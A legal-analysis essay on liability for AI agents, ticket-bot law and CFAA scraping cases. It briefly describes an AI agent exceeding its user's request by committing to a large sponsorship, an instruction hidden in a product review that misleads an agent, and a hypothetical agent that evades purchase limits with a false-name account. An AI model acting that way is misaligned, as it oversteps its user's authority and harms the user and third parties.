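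The choice matters more when an agent does a different kind of thing from what its user asked. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes an agent that is asked to arrange networking at Davos and commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. The paper proposes treating the user like someone who hires an independent contractor. The user would be liable for means they controlled or knowingly approved, and a general request to arrange meetings or speaking access would not authorize so large a payment. A court would study the log of instructions, messages and approvals to see whether the agent's interface gave the user a real chance to check the commitment first.

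This is kinder to the user than the tool theory, under which the sponsorship is the user's own act unless some other rule undoes it. But it leaves the event's organizer, who may have turned away other sponsors, with a worthless promise. When a human agent exceeds his authority, the other party can usually sue him personally. Software has no money, so agency law can't give the organizer the same remedy unless a court or legislature puts the software's provider in the agent's place. (Some recent bills would attach fiduciary duties to AI agents.)

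Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, such as their discretion and their uncertain loyalty, but finds that the conventional solutions work less well for software. *Law at the Speed of AI* takes up one of Kolt's examples, a principal's liability for an agent's torts. That liability depends on how much control the principal exercises, so a company might reduce it by leaving its AI agent unsupervised. The contractor comparison in *Acting with AI* is open to the same criticism, because a user who never checks what the agent is doing neither controls nor knowingly approves it.

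### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations General Assembly recommended UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting to its member states in December 2024. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. This one still treats software as a tool and adds an optional rule for actions by the software that its user did not expect.

The Model Law replaces the electronic agent with an "automated system", a computer system "capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention" of a person. Unlike UETA's test, which depends on how somebody uses a program, this one depends on what the system can do. Because of the word "necessary", a system still meets the definition even if a person supervises it. The definition covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, such as many AI models. The drafters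 avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own. For the same reason, the provisions refer to a system's "actions" and never to its "decisions".

UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that the parties, or someone acting for them, programmed or operated the system. But an AI agent often runs on the servers of a company that is not a party to the contract. The Model Law therefore attributes an action using whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have none, it attributes the action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". The guide says this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the café example that would almost certainly be the owner, and she could not avoid attribution just because the result surprised her.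 She could still bring a claim against the agent's provider. The guide also says that the article does not displace agency law.

The optional rule might protect her. The supplier could not rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. According to the guide, the rule extends to programming errors and third-party interference, so it would also cover the instruction hidden in a product review.

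She would have to meet both conditions, and the first may become harder to meet as people learn what AI agents get wrong. Once people commonly know that agents sometimes misread quantities, a buyer could reasonably have expected that error. The guide treats information given to the user about the system as potentially relevant, so a warning in the provider's documentation could weaken her case against the supplier.

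The second condition raises a different problem when the supplier's side is automated too, because it is unclear what the supplier "knew" if only its software saw the order. UNCITRAL's working group discussed a rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but the drafters ultimately left this to judges. Businesses can address part of the problem in advance by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

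### California's AB 316

Contract law determines whether the café owner must pay for the cups, but an AI system can also cause harm outside any contract. A company sued for such harm might argue that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and made a similar argument, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

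Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has prevented a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), discusses the Air Canada case and acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with such a defense, but the legislature still passed the bill.

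The statute defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. As in UETA, the breadth does little harm, because the only consequence of falling within the definition is losing the argument that the system acted on its own. A company whose fixed script went wrong would gain almost nothing by proving that the script was not AI, since it would then have to persuade a judge that the script had acted on its own.

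TechNet, a technology industry association, and the California Chamber of Commerce were more worried that courts would read the bill as excluding all of a defendant's evidence about its AI system. The enacted law expressly still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, concludes that the law does not create strict liability (liability without fault).

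Its effect will depend on how judges separate the barred argument from the permitted ones. A defendant can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. If the system is unpredictable, the second argument may achieve much of what the first would have. The contractor comparison from *Acting with AI* is closer to the barred argument, because a user who denies having controlled the agent's choices is very nearly claiming that it acted autonomously.

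AB 316 takes the same defense away from the developer, the modifier and the user without ranking them, and they can still dispute which of them was more at fault.

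## Ticket bots, 2007 to 2026

The contract rules of 1999 made a script's purchases binding but did not settle whether anyone may use a script to buy. That question mattered to ticket sellers because a popular concert has a fixed number of seats, and promoters often price them below what some fans would pay, so the first buyers can resell at a profit. By 2007 brokers had been using software for several years to buy tickets before other customers.

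### The software RMG sold to brokers

In 2007 Ticketmaster, which sells tickets online for venues and promoters, sued RMG Technologies over software that RMG supplied to brokers. One broker, Chris Kovach, said that he chose an event and the kind of seats he wanted, and programs that RMG called "workers" searched for them, sometimes more than a hundred at once, and alerted him when they found a match. Kovach placed over 9,500 orders, for 24,000 tickets. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote in *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc.* (2007) that another client made more than 600,000 requests in one day, or about seven a second. Ticketmaster's terms allowed one request every three seconds, or 28,800 a day.

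The terms also prohibited "any robot, spider or other automated device". RMG's president, Cipriano Garibay, said he could only guess what that meant. He argued that his product was a browser that needed a person to operate it, and that every computer program involves a good deal of automation. Judge Audrey Collins called this argument specious. The clause gave robots and spiders as examples, and RMG had advertised that its product would let a customer "do the work of a dozen people at once". A computer consultant also testified that a program could need a person to set it up and still send automated requests afterwards.

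Garibay's objection to the wording had some merit, though it did not help his product. The consultant identified automation by speed, since no one could send several requests a second by hand. That test would miss a script that waited four seconds between requests. Collins did not need to decide exactly what counted as automated, because the software also broke the terms on request frequency and on interfering with the site.

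Collins granted a preliminary injunction on three theories, the first of which was copyright. A computer makes a temporary copy of each web page it displays, and she treated the terms of use as a license to make those copies. Anyone who broke the terms exceeded the license and infringed Ticketmaster's copyright in its pages. On that reasoning, a fan who reloaded a ticket page twice in three seconds also infringed. RMG must have visited the site to build and test its software, so it had probably infringed directly, and it was also liable for giving brokers the means to infringe.

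The second theory came from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that prohibits supplying tools designed to get past technical protections on copyrighted works. RMG objected that Ticketmaster used its CAPTCHA to regulate ticket sales, not to protect web pages. That was surely Ticketmaster's purpose, but the DMCA's test is how a protection operates, and most automated programs could not reach the purchase pages without solving the CAPTCHA. The third theory was breach of contract. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act failed at this stage only because Ticketmaster had not shown that RMG caused the required $5,000 in losses.

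RMG also argued that Ticketmaster lost nothing, since it received the full price and its fees no matter who bought the seats. Collins found that the harm was lost goodwill. Tickets for the Hannah Montana tour had sold out within hours and sometimes minutes, and many customers suspected Ticketmaster of colluding with brokers. Goldman, in *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, asked why promoters did not auction the seats, since below-market prices give the first buyers a windfall and encourage people to game the sale. Promoters who want to keep prices low do need some way to ration the seats, but copyright law was an odd tool for that purpose.

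### What the BOTS Act prohibits

Congress addressed the rationing problem directly in December 2016 with the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, or BOTS Act. The Act does not define a bot, and the word "bots" appears only in its abbreviated title. It mentions software only in its exceptions.

Its main prohibition bars "any person" from circumventing a security measure or other technical control on a website or online service. The ticket issuer must use that control either to enforce posted limits on how many tickets people can buy or to protect "posted online ticket purchasing order rules". A limit doesn't count if it is secret or if it appears only in the terms, with no technology to enforce it. Circumventing the control is a violation even if the person never exceeds the limit.

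The Act does not define "circumvent." The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, called the language quite broad and noted that circumventing a security measure can create liability even if the measure is not particularly robust.

The law also prohibits selling, or offering to sell, a ticket obtained through circumvention if the seller took part in the circumvention, had the ability to control it, or knew or should have known about it. This prohibition can therefore apply to a dealer who never visited the ticket site.

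The exceptions let people create or use software to investigate violations or to study flaws in the controls. A researcher can test whether a ticket site's queue is easy to bypass if she does it to advance knowledge of computer security or help develop a security product.

The Act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar events that are open to the public, take place in venues that hold more than 200 people, and involve some interstate marketing or ticket sales. It doesn't cover shows at a 150-seat comedy club or restaurant reservations. An "event ticket" includes a right to buy a ticket later, so a presale code can count.

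The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state officials enforce the Act. It gives ticket sellers no right to sue, so they still have to rely on other laws, as Ticketmaster did when it sued a broker called Prestige. Proskauer reported that in January 2018 the court let Ticketmaster's DMCA and contract claims proceed and dismissed its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claims, with permission to amend them. The parties later settled. The settlement barred Prestige from circumventing controls that enforce purchase limits, in wording close to the BOTS Act's. It also restricted activity on Ticketmaster's site at rates faster than a person could manage with a standard browser, a test of speed like the consultant's.

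The House of Representatives had earlier passed a different bill, the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, which would have prohibited selling software "primarily designed or produced" to get around purchase limits. That phrase closely follows the DMCA provision that RMG lost under. Congress instead enacted the Senate's text, which avoids arguments about what a program was designed for but has no clause about supplying software. A company that, like RMG, sells tools and leaves the buying and reselling to its customers does not clearly violate either of the Act's prohibitions.

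### Laws that define the software

New York, by contrast, defined the tool. Its 2016 law, which Justia reproduces in *Ticket purchasing software* (2016), prohibited "automated ticket purchasing software", meaning any machine, device or program that "navigates or runs automated tasks" on ticket websites to bypass security measures. A broker could argue that the law didn't cover him because his staff typed every order by hand.

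The legislature later rewrote the definition. The version on the New York State Senate's page, *Ticket purchasing software*, drops "automated" and covers anything that bypasses the controls "on its own or with human assistance". It also extends from websites to apps and phone systems. These changes close the gap, but the definition now excludes little. When someone uses a laptop to buy extra seats under a false name, the laptop is a machine that has arguably bypassed a purchase limit with human assistance. Whether a purchase is lawful now depends on whether it bypasses a control, as it does under the federal Act.

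New York's law covers some people the federal law may miss. A licensed reseller who intentionally keeps an interest in the operation of ticket-buying software can lose its license and be barred from holding one for up to three years, according to FindLaw's *Ticket purchasing software*.

Britain's *Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations 2018* apply where people can buy tickets at least partly online and the offer limits how many each purchaser may buy. They make it an offence to use software "designed to enable or facilitate completion of any part" of the purchase, if the user intends to exceed the limit and wants someone to make money from it. *Secondary ticketing*, by the law firm Wiggin, describes this as an offence of using bots, but the software clause is much wider, since autofill and ordinary browsers also facilitate part of a purchase.

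The intent requirement narrows the British offence. A fan who uses a second account to get eight seats for her family, where the limit is six, commits no offence in Britain unless someone is to profit. The American Act has no such requirement, so she may have violated it by circumventing the technical control that enforces the limit. The British rule is wider in one way, because it requires only a limit in the conditions of sale, not a technical control. Its weakness is that prosecutors have to prove what the buyer intended.

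### Two rounds of enforcement

The FTC brought its first BOTS Act cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed. It accused three New York brokers of using bots, hiding their internet addresses and buying through fictitious accounts. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in civil penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

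The FTC brought no further BOTS Act cases until 2025. That March, President Trump issued an executive order on live entertainment that called for more aggressive enforcement. In August, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland-based resale business. *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (Moderelli, 2025) describes the suit as only the second enforcement of the law.

The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group and its co-defendants obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used them to buy at least 107,265 tickets between November 2022 and December 2023. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, they allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six per account, so whether the buyers broke the limit depends on whether it applies to each account or to the person using it.

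In July 2026 the FTC settled with another broker, Elite Events and Tickets. The case resembles that of the twenty paid clickers who evaded the restaurant-booking ban. Elite allegedly advertised earnings of $400 to $600 a week and recruited hundreds of people, many of them in countries such as Egypt and the Philippines, who bought tickets for it through accounts in false names or employees' names and used proxy servers to hide their locations. According to *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (Sicurella, 2026), the FTC said that Elite had acquired more than 100,000 tickets since 2022 and made over $3.5 million in profit. Elite neither admitted nor denied this. The judgment was for about $10.8 million, but Elite has to pay only $300,000 unless it lied about its finances. That is less than a tenth of the alleged profit, so it is a weak deterrent.

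### Are people with many accounts "bots"?

In July 2025, before the FTC sued it, Key Investment Group asked a federal court to block enforcement, saying that its practices were standard in the resale industry, according to Pollstar's *Secondary Seller Sues FTC To Stop BOTS Act Enforcement* (2025). The judge changed his mind and dismissed that suit in June 2026, concluding that the resellers could raise their constitutional arguments in the FTC's own case, as Koenig (2026) reported in *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*.

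The company's main defense in that case relied on the law's title. Its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that Congress meant only to stop people from using bots, and that humans using digital tools had bought the company's tickets. It also argued that the Act was too vague to apply to anyone who didn't use a bot, and that Ticketmaster knew about and approved of the company's methods.

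In April 2026, Chief Judge George Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected the first argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). He held that the Act covers "any person" and that an acronym cannot narrow its text. He added that people working together could cause the same harm as bots. Two senators, including Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, had filed a brief saying that the law was never just about bots. The brief is weak evidence of what Congress meant because it was written nine years after the vote, but Russell had already reached his conclusion from the text.

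He also held that the Act was not vague, because an ordinary person could understand a rule against circumventing a ticket seller's security measures. He said the Act applied even if a seller enforced its policies weakly.

Besides the accounts, the FTC listed the company's thousands of credit card numbers, proxy services that supplied many internet addresses, and hundreds of SIM cards, some in "SIM boxes" that hold many cards at once. A site can tie each account to a phone number, so a buyer with many accounts may need many SIM cards. The FTC had alleged enough to proceed, but Russell left for a later stage whether the company's use of SIM cards, addresses and accounts was circumvention, and whether Ticketmaster had encouraged the buying.

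The buying methods are the harder part of the case. An invented name defeats a check on who is buying, and Ticketmaster's policy prohibits accounts with false information. But an account borrowed from a willing cousin contains nothing false, and privacy-minded people also change their internet addresses. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) reports that the company filed its answer in May and that the FTC asked the court in June to strike six of the company's defenses. No court had yet ruled on the methods.

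### Ticketmaster as defendant

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster knowingly tolerated brokers with thousands of fake accounts, gave them software to manage their tickets, and collected fees on both the original sale and the resale (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). The resale fees came to $3.7 billion from 2019 to 2024.

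Ticketmaster replied that the Act was designed to help ticket issuers and applied only to resellers (Godoy, 2026, *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*). It also complained that the FTC had not identified specific tickets that scalpers obtained by evading Ticketmaster's controls. In September 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case.

The text makes Ticketmaster's first argument difficult, since "any person" can hardly include human buyers but exclude ticket companies. Ticketmaster has a better argument that brokers are the ones selling on its resale marketplace, because the Act applies to those who "sell or offer to sell" an unlawfully obtained ticket.

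In its answer to the suit, Live Nation also warned that holding ticket companies liable for evasion would push them to abandon ticket limits and controls, because a company with neither faces no liability under the Act (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Live Nation describes the statute correctly, but its prediction is less convincing because it assumes that ticket companies alone decide whether to have limits. Artists and promoters want them too, and might object if Ticketmaster dropped them.

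In November 2026 the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike ten of Live Nation's twelve remaining defenses. The FTC wants a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation wants one in October 2028, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026).

### Durable wording, little enforcement

The BOTS Act's wording was the same in May 2026 as when Congress passed it, according to CustomsMobile's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention of ticket access*, a copy of the federal code. New York, however, had to replace a definition that human buyers could sidestep. This is modest evidence for defining the prohibited conduct rather than the software. The evidence is limited because the Act went almost unenforced for most of its first nine years, and an unenforced law rarely needs amending.

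The definition does not seem to explain the lack of enforcement. Spotting evasion requires matching accounts, cards and addresses, and the ticket company holds most of those records. If the FTC is right about Ticketmaster, the company best placed to report the brokers was earning fees from their resales. Only the government can sue under the Act. When it has won, the brokers have paid only a small part of the judgment.

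### An AI agent buys two seats

Suppose a concert has a six-ticket limit and a fan asks her AI agent to buy two seats. The agent logs in to her account, waits in the online queue and pays with her card. The purchase is lawful under the BOTS Act, even though software made it, because no one circumvented a control. It is also lawful under the New York and British rules.

The answer is less clear if the site shows a CAPTCHA and the agent solves it. The federal Act prohibits getting around a control that enforces the limit, whether or not the buyer exceeds it, so the FTC could argue that even a two-seat purchase violates the Act. The fan would commit no offence in Britain, because she doesn't intend to exceed the limit.

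The phrase "order rules" creates a similar risk. It may only mean rules about who gets to buy first. But if it covers any rule about placing orders, a ticket seller could post a rule against AI agents and install software to detect them. An agent that disguised itself as a person would then be circumventing a control that protects a posted rule. Each seller could in effect set its own definition of a bot under federal law, which would raise Garibay's question about what counts as an "automated device" again.

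Suppose the fan wants twelve seats and her agent opens a second account under an invented name. The FTC accuses Key Investment Group of doing the same on a larger scale, and the prohibition applies whether or not software is used. If she told the agent to use a false name, she is the obvious person to hold responsible. If she asked only for twelve seats and never learned how it got them, a court would have to decide whether to attribute the agent's circumvention to her. The Act does not explicitly require intent, but she might escape a fine, because the FTC can collect civil penalties only from someone who knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was unlawful. In Britain she would be safe if the extra seats were for friends at face value, but at risk if she planned to resell them.

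The agent's provider may be harder to hold liable, because the Act has no clause on supplying software. A ticket seller could try the legal theories that worked against RMG, but RMG had advertised its product as a way around Ticketmaster's blocks, which the maker of a general-purpose assistant probably would not do. Amazon's suit against Perplexity also raises the question of when a supplier is liable for what its software does on a user's behalf.

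## Scraping and authorization, 2008 to 2025

A ticket broker violates the BOTS Act by getting around a control, but a scraper that reads public pages may meet no control until the site's owner notices and objects. The owner's lawyers then often invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which uses the phrase "without authorization" but doesn't define it. Most of the decisions interpreting that phrase for scrapers came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and the trial courts below it.

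### Craigslist bans one visitor

In 2012 the classified ads site Craigslist sued 3Taps. It alleged that 3Taps copied every ad as soon as it was posted, sold other developers access to the copies, and ran a website, craiggers.com, that reproduced practically all of Craigslist. Craigslist had written to 3Taps that the company and its employees could no longer use the site "for any reason", and had blocked the IP addresses 3Taps was using. 3Taps switched to other addresses, used proxy servers to conceal itself, and kept copying.

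Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California held early in *Craigslist Inc. v. 3Taps Inc.* (2013) that breaking Craigslist's terms of use did not violate the CFAA. He then considered Craigslist's cease-and-desist letter and its block on 3Taps's IP addresses, and held that an owner who opens a website to everybody can withdraw permission from one visitor.

Breyer gave "authorization" its ordinary meaning of permission from someone with the power to give it. The Ninth Circuit had used that meaning in 2009 in the case of an employee who emailed his employer's documents to himself. It held that only the employer's actions, not the employee's own disloyalty, could end his authorization. On this view, Craigslist had given permission to everyone and then withdrawn it from 3Taps. 3Taps replied that Congress meant to protect only private information. Breyer answered that a neighboring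 provision covers only "nonpublic" government computers, so Congress knew how to write such a limit and had left it out here.

3Taps also relied on *United States v. Nosal* (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit had refused to make it a crime to break an employer's rules on using its data, partly because hardly anyone reads such rules. Breyer thought a ban was different because a banned visitor has to know only one rule, to stay away. 3Taps must have known that rule because it had to evade the block. He compared Craigslist to a shop that is open to the public but bans a disruptive customer.

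The comparison is more useful on notice than on how much conduct the Act would cover. Craigslist's letter covered 3Taps's employees as well as its scraper, so an employee who had read the letter and then looked on Craigslist for a used sofa would arguably have accessed a computer without authorization. The digital rights group EFF welcomed Breyer's requirement of more than a breach of terms or a letter, but argued that the Act requires hacking, such as cracking a password. Breyer left it to Congress to draw that kind of line.

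### Power Ventures and its users' consent

Unlike 3Taps, which copied ads that anyone could read, Power Ventures worked inside people's Facebook accounts, with their agreement. Its website, Power.com, showed a user her contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who brought in a hundred friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power's software posted the offer on Facebook from her account as an event, a photo or a status update. When the post was an event, Facebook's system often emailed the invitations itself, and more than 60,000 emails went out.

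Facebook found out on December 1 and sent a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also tried to get Power to sign its developer terms. It blocked Power's IP address, but Power changed addresses. Soon after the letter arrived, Power's chief executive, Steven Vachani, wrote that Power should be ready to turn any block into a "national battle that gets us huge attention".

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that Power acted without authorization once it had received Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. Until then, Judge Susan Graber wrote, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough, much as someone might let a friend log in to her email. Graber compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and is thrown out of the bank for carrying a shotgun. To get back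 to the box, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

Graber's bank example is easier to decide than Power's case because the man in it carries a shotgun. Most people would side with the bank against an armed man, but Power had sent invitations that its users approved, and Graber held in the same opinion that the messages were not misleading under the federal spam law. If the bank had banned the man because he worked for a rival bank, the friend would seem to have a stronger right to choose who fetched her jewelry.

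Graber drew two rules from the earlier cases. A person violates the CFAA by accessing a computer without permission or after the owner has explicitly revoked it, but breaking a site's terms of use, "without more", is not a violation. She admitted in a footnote that the rules could conflict if a site's terms automatically revoked the permission of anyone who broke them. She wrote in another footnote that getting past an IP block is not enough by itself, because a blocked user may not know about the block or may think a roommate on the same address caused it. A letter addressed to the visitor therefore counted for more than a technical barrier, even though the CFAA is a law against breaking into computers.

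The trial court had awarded Facebook just over $3 million in statutory damages. The Ninth Circuit threw out the award and told the lower court to count only what Power did after the letter. But it accepted that the hours Facebook's staff spent responding to Power were a "loss" of more than the required $5,000.

In March 2026 a trial judge extended the rule to Perplexity's AI shopping agent, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit vacated her order because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

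### Public profiles on LinkedIn

hiQ Labs sold employers information about their own staff. Its bots collected names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that members had made public. One of its products, Keeper, then picked out the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit. LinkedIn staff had gone to hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one of them won an award there. In May 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter that cited the CFAA and announced that it was blocking hiQ's scraping. hiQ sued, and a trial judge, Edward Chen, ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and stop blocking hiQ from the public profiles.

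hiQ had received a letter and met a block, as 3Taps had, so on Breyer's reasoning it should have lost. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld Chen's order in 2019, and did so again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. Judge Marsha Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, reasoned that the word "authorization" suggests a place that is normally closed. Where anyone may enter without asking, shutting out one visitor is a ban, and she didn't think people would call that visitor's entry unauthorized.

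In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, Judge Berzon relied partly on a 1984 House report that compared the offense of unauthorized access to "breaking and entering". She sorted computers into those open to the general public, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. A visitor acts without authorization only in the last case. She distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook's pages were behind a password.

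Berzon also answered Breyer's argument from the word "nonpublic". Congress added the word to the provision on government computers in 1996 to make clear, according to a Senate report, that someone allowed to read an agency's public web pages could still be guilty of getting into its other computers. This weakens Breyer's inference a good deal, though Congress still chose to leave the word out of the provision on everyone else's computers. Since the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, Berzon resolved the remaining doubt in favor of the narrower reading.

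In a footnote to hiQ v. LinkedIn, Judge Berzon defined a bot as an application that performs automated tasks such as retrieving information. Her reasoning didn't depend on that definition, because a recruiter who reads one public profile has the same access as a program that copies a million. The ruling also wasn't final. hiQ would probably have gone out of business without Judge Chen's order, so under the Ninth Circuit's test for preliminary orders it only had to raise "serious questions" about the law.

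### Van Buren's gates

The Supreme Court sent *hiQ* back because of a case that involved no bot. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a license plate for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He searched a police database with his own valid login, though his department allowed him to use it only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

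Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) reversed the conviction based on the word "so". The Act covers someone who uses her access to get information that she "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as including any limit on the circumstances of a search, such as a workplace rule. Barrett read it as referring back to the method just mentioned in the definition, using a computer one may access. Under her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the Act by getting into Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a bad reason. Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a given part of it.

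Barrett wrote that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people, including employees who read the news at work and people who use a pseudonym on Facebook. Whether an employee had committed a crime could also depend on whether the employer worded the same policy as a limit on access or as a limit on use. She thought it implausible that so much should depend on "the drafting practices of private parties". The same objection applies to websites. If breaking a site's terms were a crime, each site would in effect decide what was criminal, including through its own definition of a bot.

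A footnote in *Van Buren* left open whether a barrier to access must be technological or can also consist of "limits contained in contracts or policies". The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, thought the ruling had answered that question. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Justice Barrett's opinion cited five times, told the ABA Journal, in *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, that the decision "doesn't answer everything". Schneier is right about where Barrett's argument leads, but a site could still write "no automated program may enter" and argue that this limits entry rather than the purpose of access, as the rule in Van Buren's case did, and the Court has not ruled that argument out.

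Berzon applied *Van Buren*'s gates analogy in her second *hiQ* opinion, writing that a computer that hosts public pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". She also noted that *Van Buren* had abrogated the First Circuit's 2001 ruling against the student travel company Explorica, a ruling that had depended on a confidentiality agreement.

Barrett's opinion created another obstacle for site owners by describing the "damage" and "loss" for which a victim can sue as technological harms, such as corrupted files. Berzon observed that LinkedIn had alleged no such harm. Copying a page does not corrupt it, so on a strict reading many scraping suits would fail even if the scraper had bypassed an access restriction.

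Ryanair required customers to log in before they could book. It sued Booking.com's owner in Delaware, alleging that outside companies got past the login to obtain tickets for Booking.com's customers. In July 2024 a jury found that Booking.com had induced a third party to access the part of the site behind the login without authorization and with intent to defraud. The jury put the loss at $5,000, the minimum needed to sue. In January 2025 Judge William Bryson set the verdict aside because Ryanair had not proved a loss of that size.

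### What "automated means" covers

A site owner who can't use the CFAA to protect public pages can still try a contract claim. Facebook's terms, as quoted in the litigation described below, say that a user may not "access or collect data from our Products using automated means" without permission. Read literally, the clause covers most ordinary visits. A browser automatically fetches the pictures on a page, and a phone can check for new messages while in its owner's pocket. A blind user's screen reader collects the text of every page she opens. RMG's president made much the same point about ticket software in 2007.

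The clause lets Facebook give permission, even silently, so nobody expects it to sue the blind user. In practice, such a clause lets the site choose whom to act against. LinkedIn used express permission in the same way. Its robots.txt file barred bots in general but made an exception for Google's crawler, which collects public profiles just as hiQ's bots did.

Other sites listed the kinds of software they meant, but their terms often covered more than that. Craigslist's terms, as quoted by the lawyer Scott Hervey, named "spiders, robots, crawlers, scrapers, framing, iframes or RSS feeds" (RSS is a format for publishing site updates so that other programs can collect them). LinkedIn's user agreement banned "bots or other automated methods". A separate clause banned copying profiles by any means, including "manual work", so a recruiter who wrote a candidate's job title on a notepad would break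 it. eBay's ban in 2000 on copying by a "manual process" was too broad in the same way.

### How hiQ lost

The court order gave hiQ access to LinkedIn's profiles but didn't save its business. Judge Chen dissolved the order in August 2022 because hiQ was essentially defunct, according to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v hiQ Landmark Data Scraping Suit Provides Guidance to Data Scrapers* (2022). In November he held that LinkedIn could enforce its contractual bans on scraping and fake profiles. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that he also rejected hiQ's claims for unfair competition and interference with its customers' contracts. The Ninth Circuit had relied on the interference claim when it upheld the order.

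hiQ had a decent defense on the scraping itself. LinkedIn had known about it for years, so a jury might have found that LinkedIn had waived its right to object, and Chen left that for trial. He did not need a trial on hiQ's "turkers", temporary workers who logged in to LinkedIn and checked by eye that hiQ had identified the right people. When LinkedIn caught them, they opened false accounts, according to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022). The law firm ZwillGen reports that Chen held hiQ liable for the fake profiles. After five years of litigation about bots, the breach that LinkedIn could prove without a trial was the work of people looking at pages. The companies settled the next month, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

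Berzon remarked that LinkedIn had terminated hiQ's status as a user but had not explained how it could then hold hiQ to the user agreement. A site that closes a scraper's account may free the scraper from its terms for the future. This problem came up again in the next dispute.

### Bright Data logs off

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraped data and scraping tools. It offered a set of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had once been a customer, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog. In late November 2022 Meta told Bright Data to stop scraping its sites. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts, which it said it used only for advertising. It closed them on December 4, wrote that it rejected Meta's terms "in any context for any reason", and kept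 scraping. Meta sued for breach of contract.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Chen of the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data after finding no evidence that the company had scraped while logged in. Meta pointed out that Bright Data's tools could get past CAPTCHAs. Chen answered, quoting Kerr, that a CAPTCHA slows visitors down, whereas a password keeps out people who don't have it. In 2007, Judge Collins had decided that getting past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so bypassing a CAPTCHA can violate one federal law without being unauthorized access under another.

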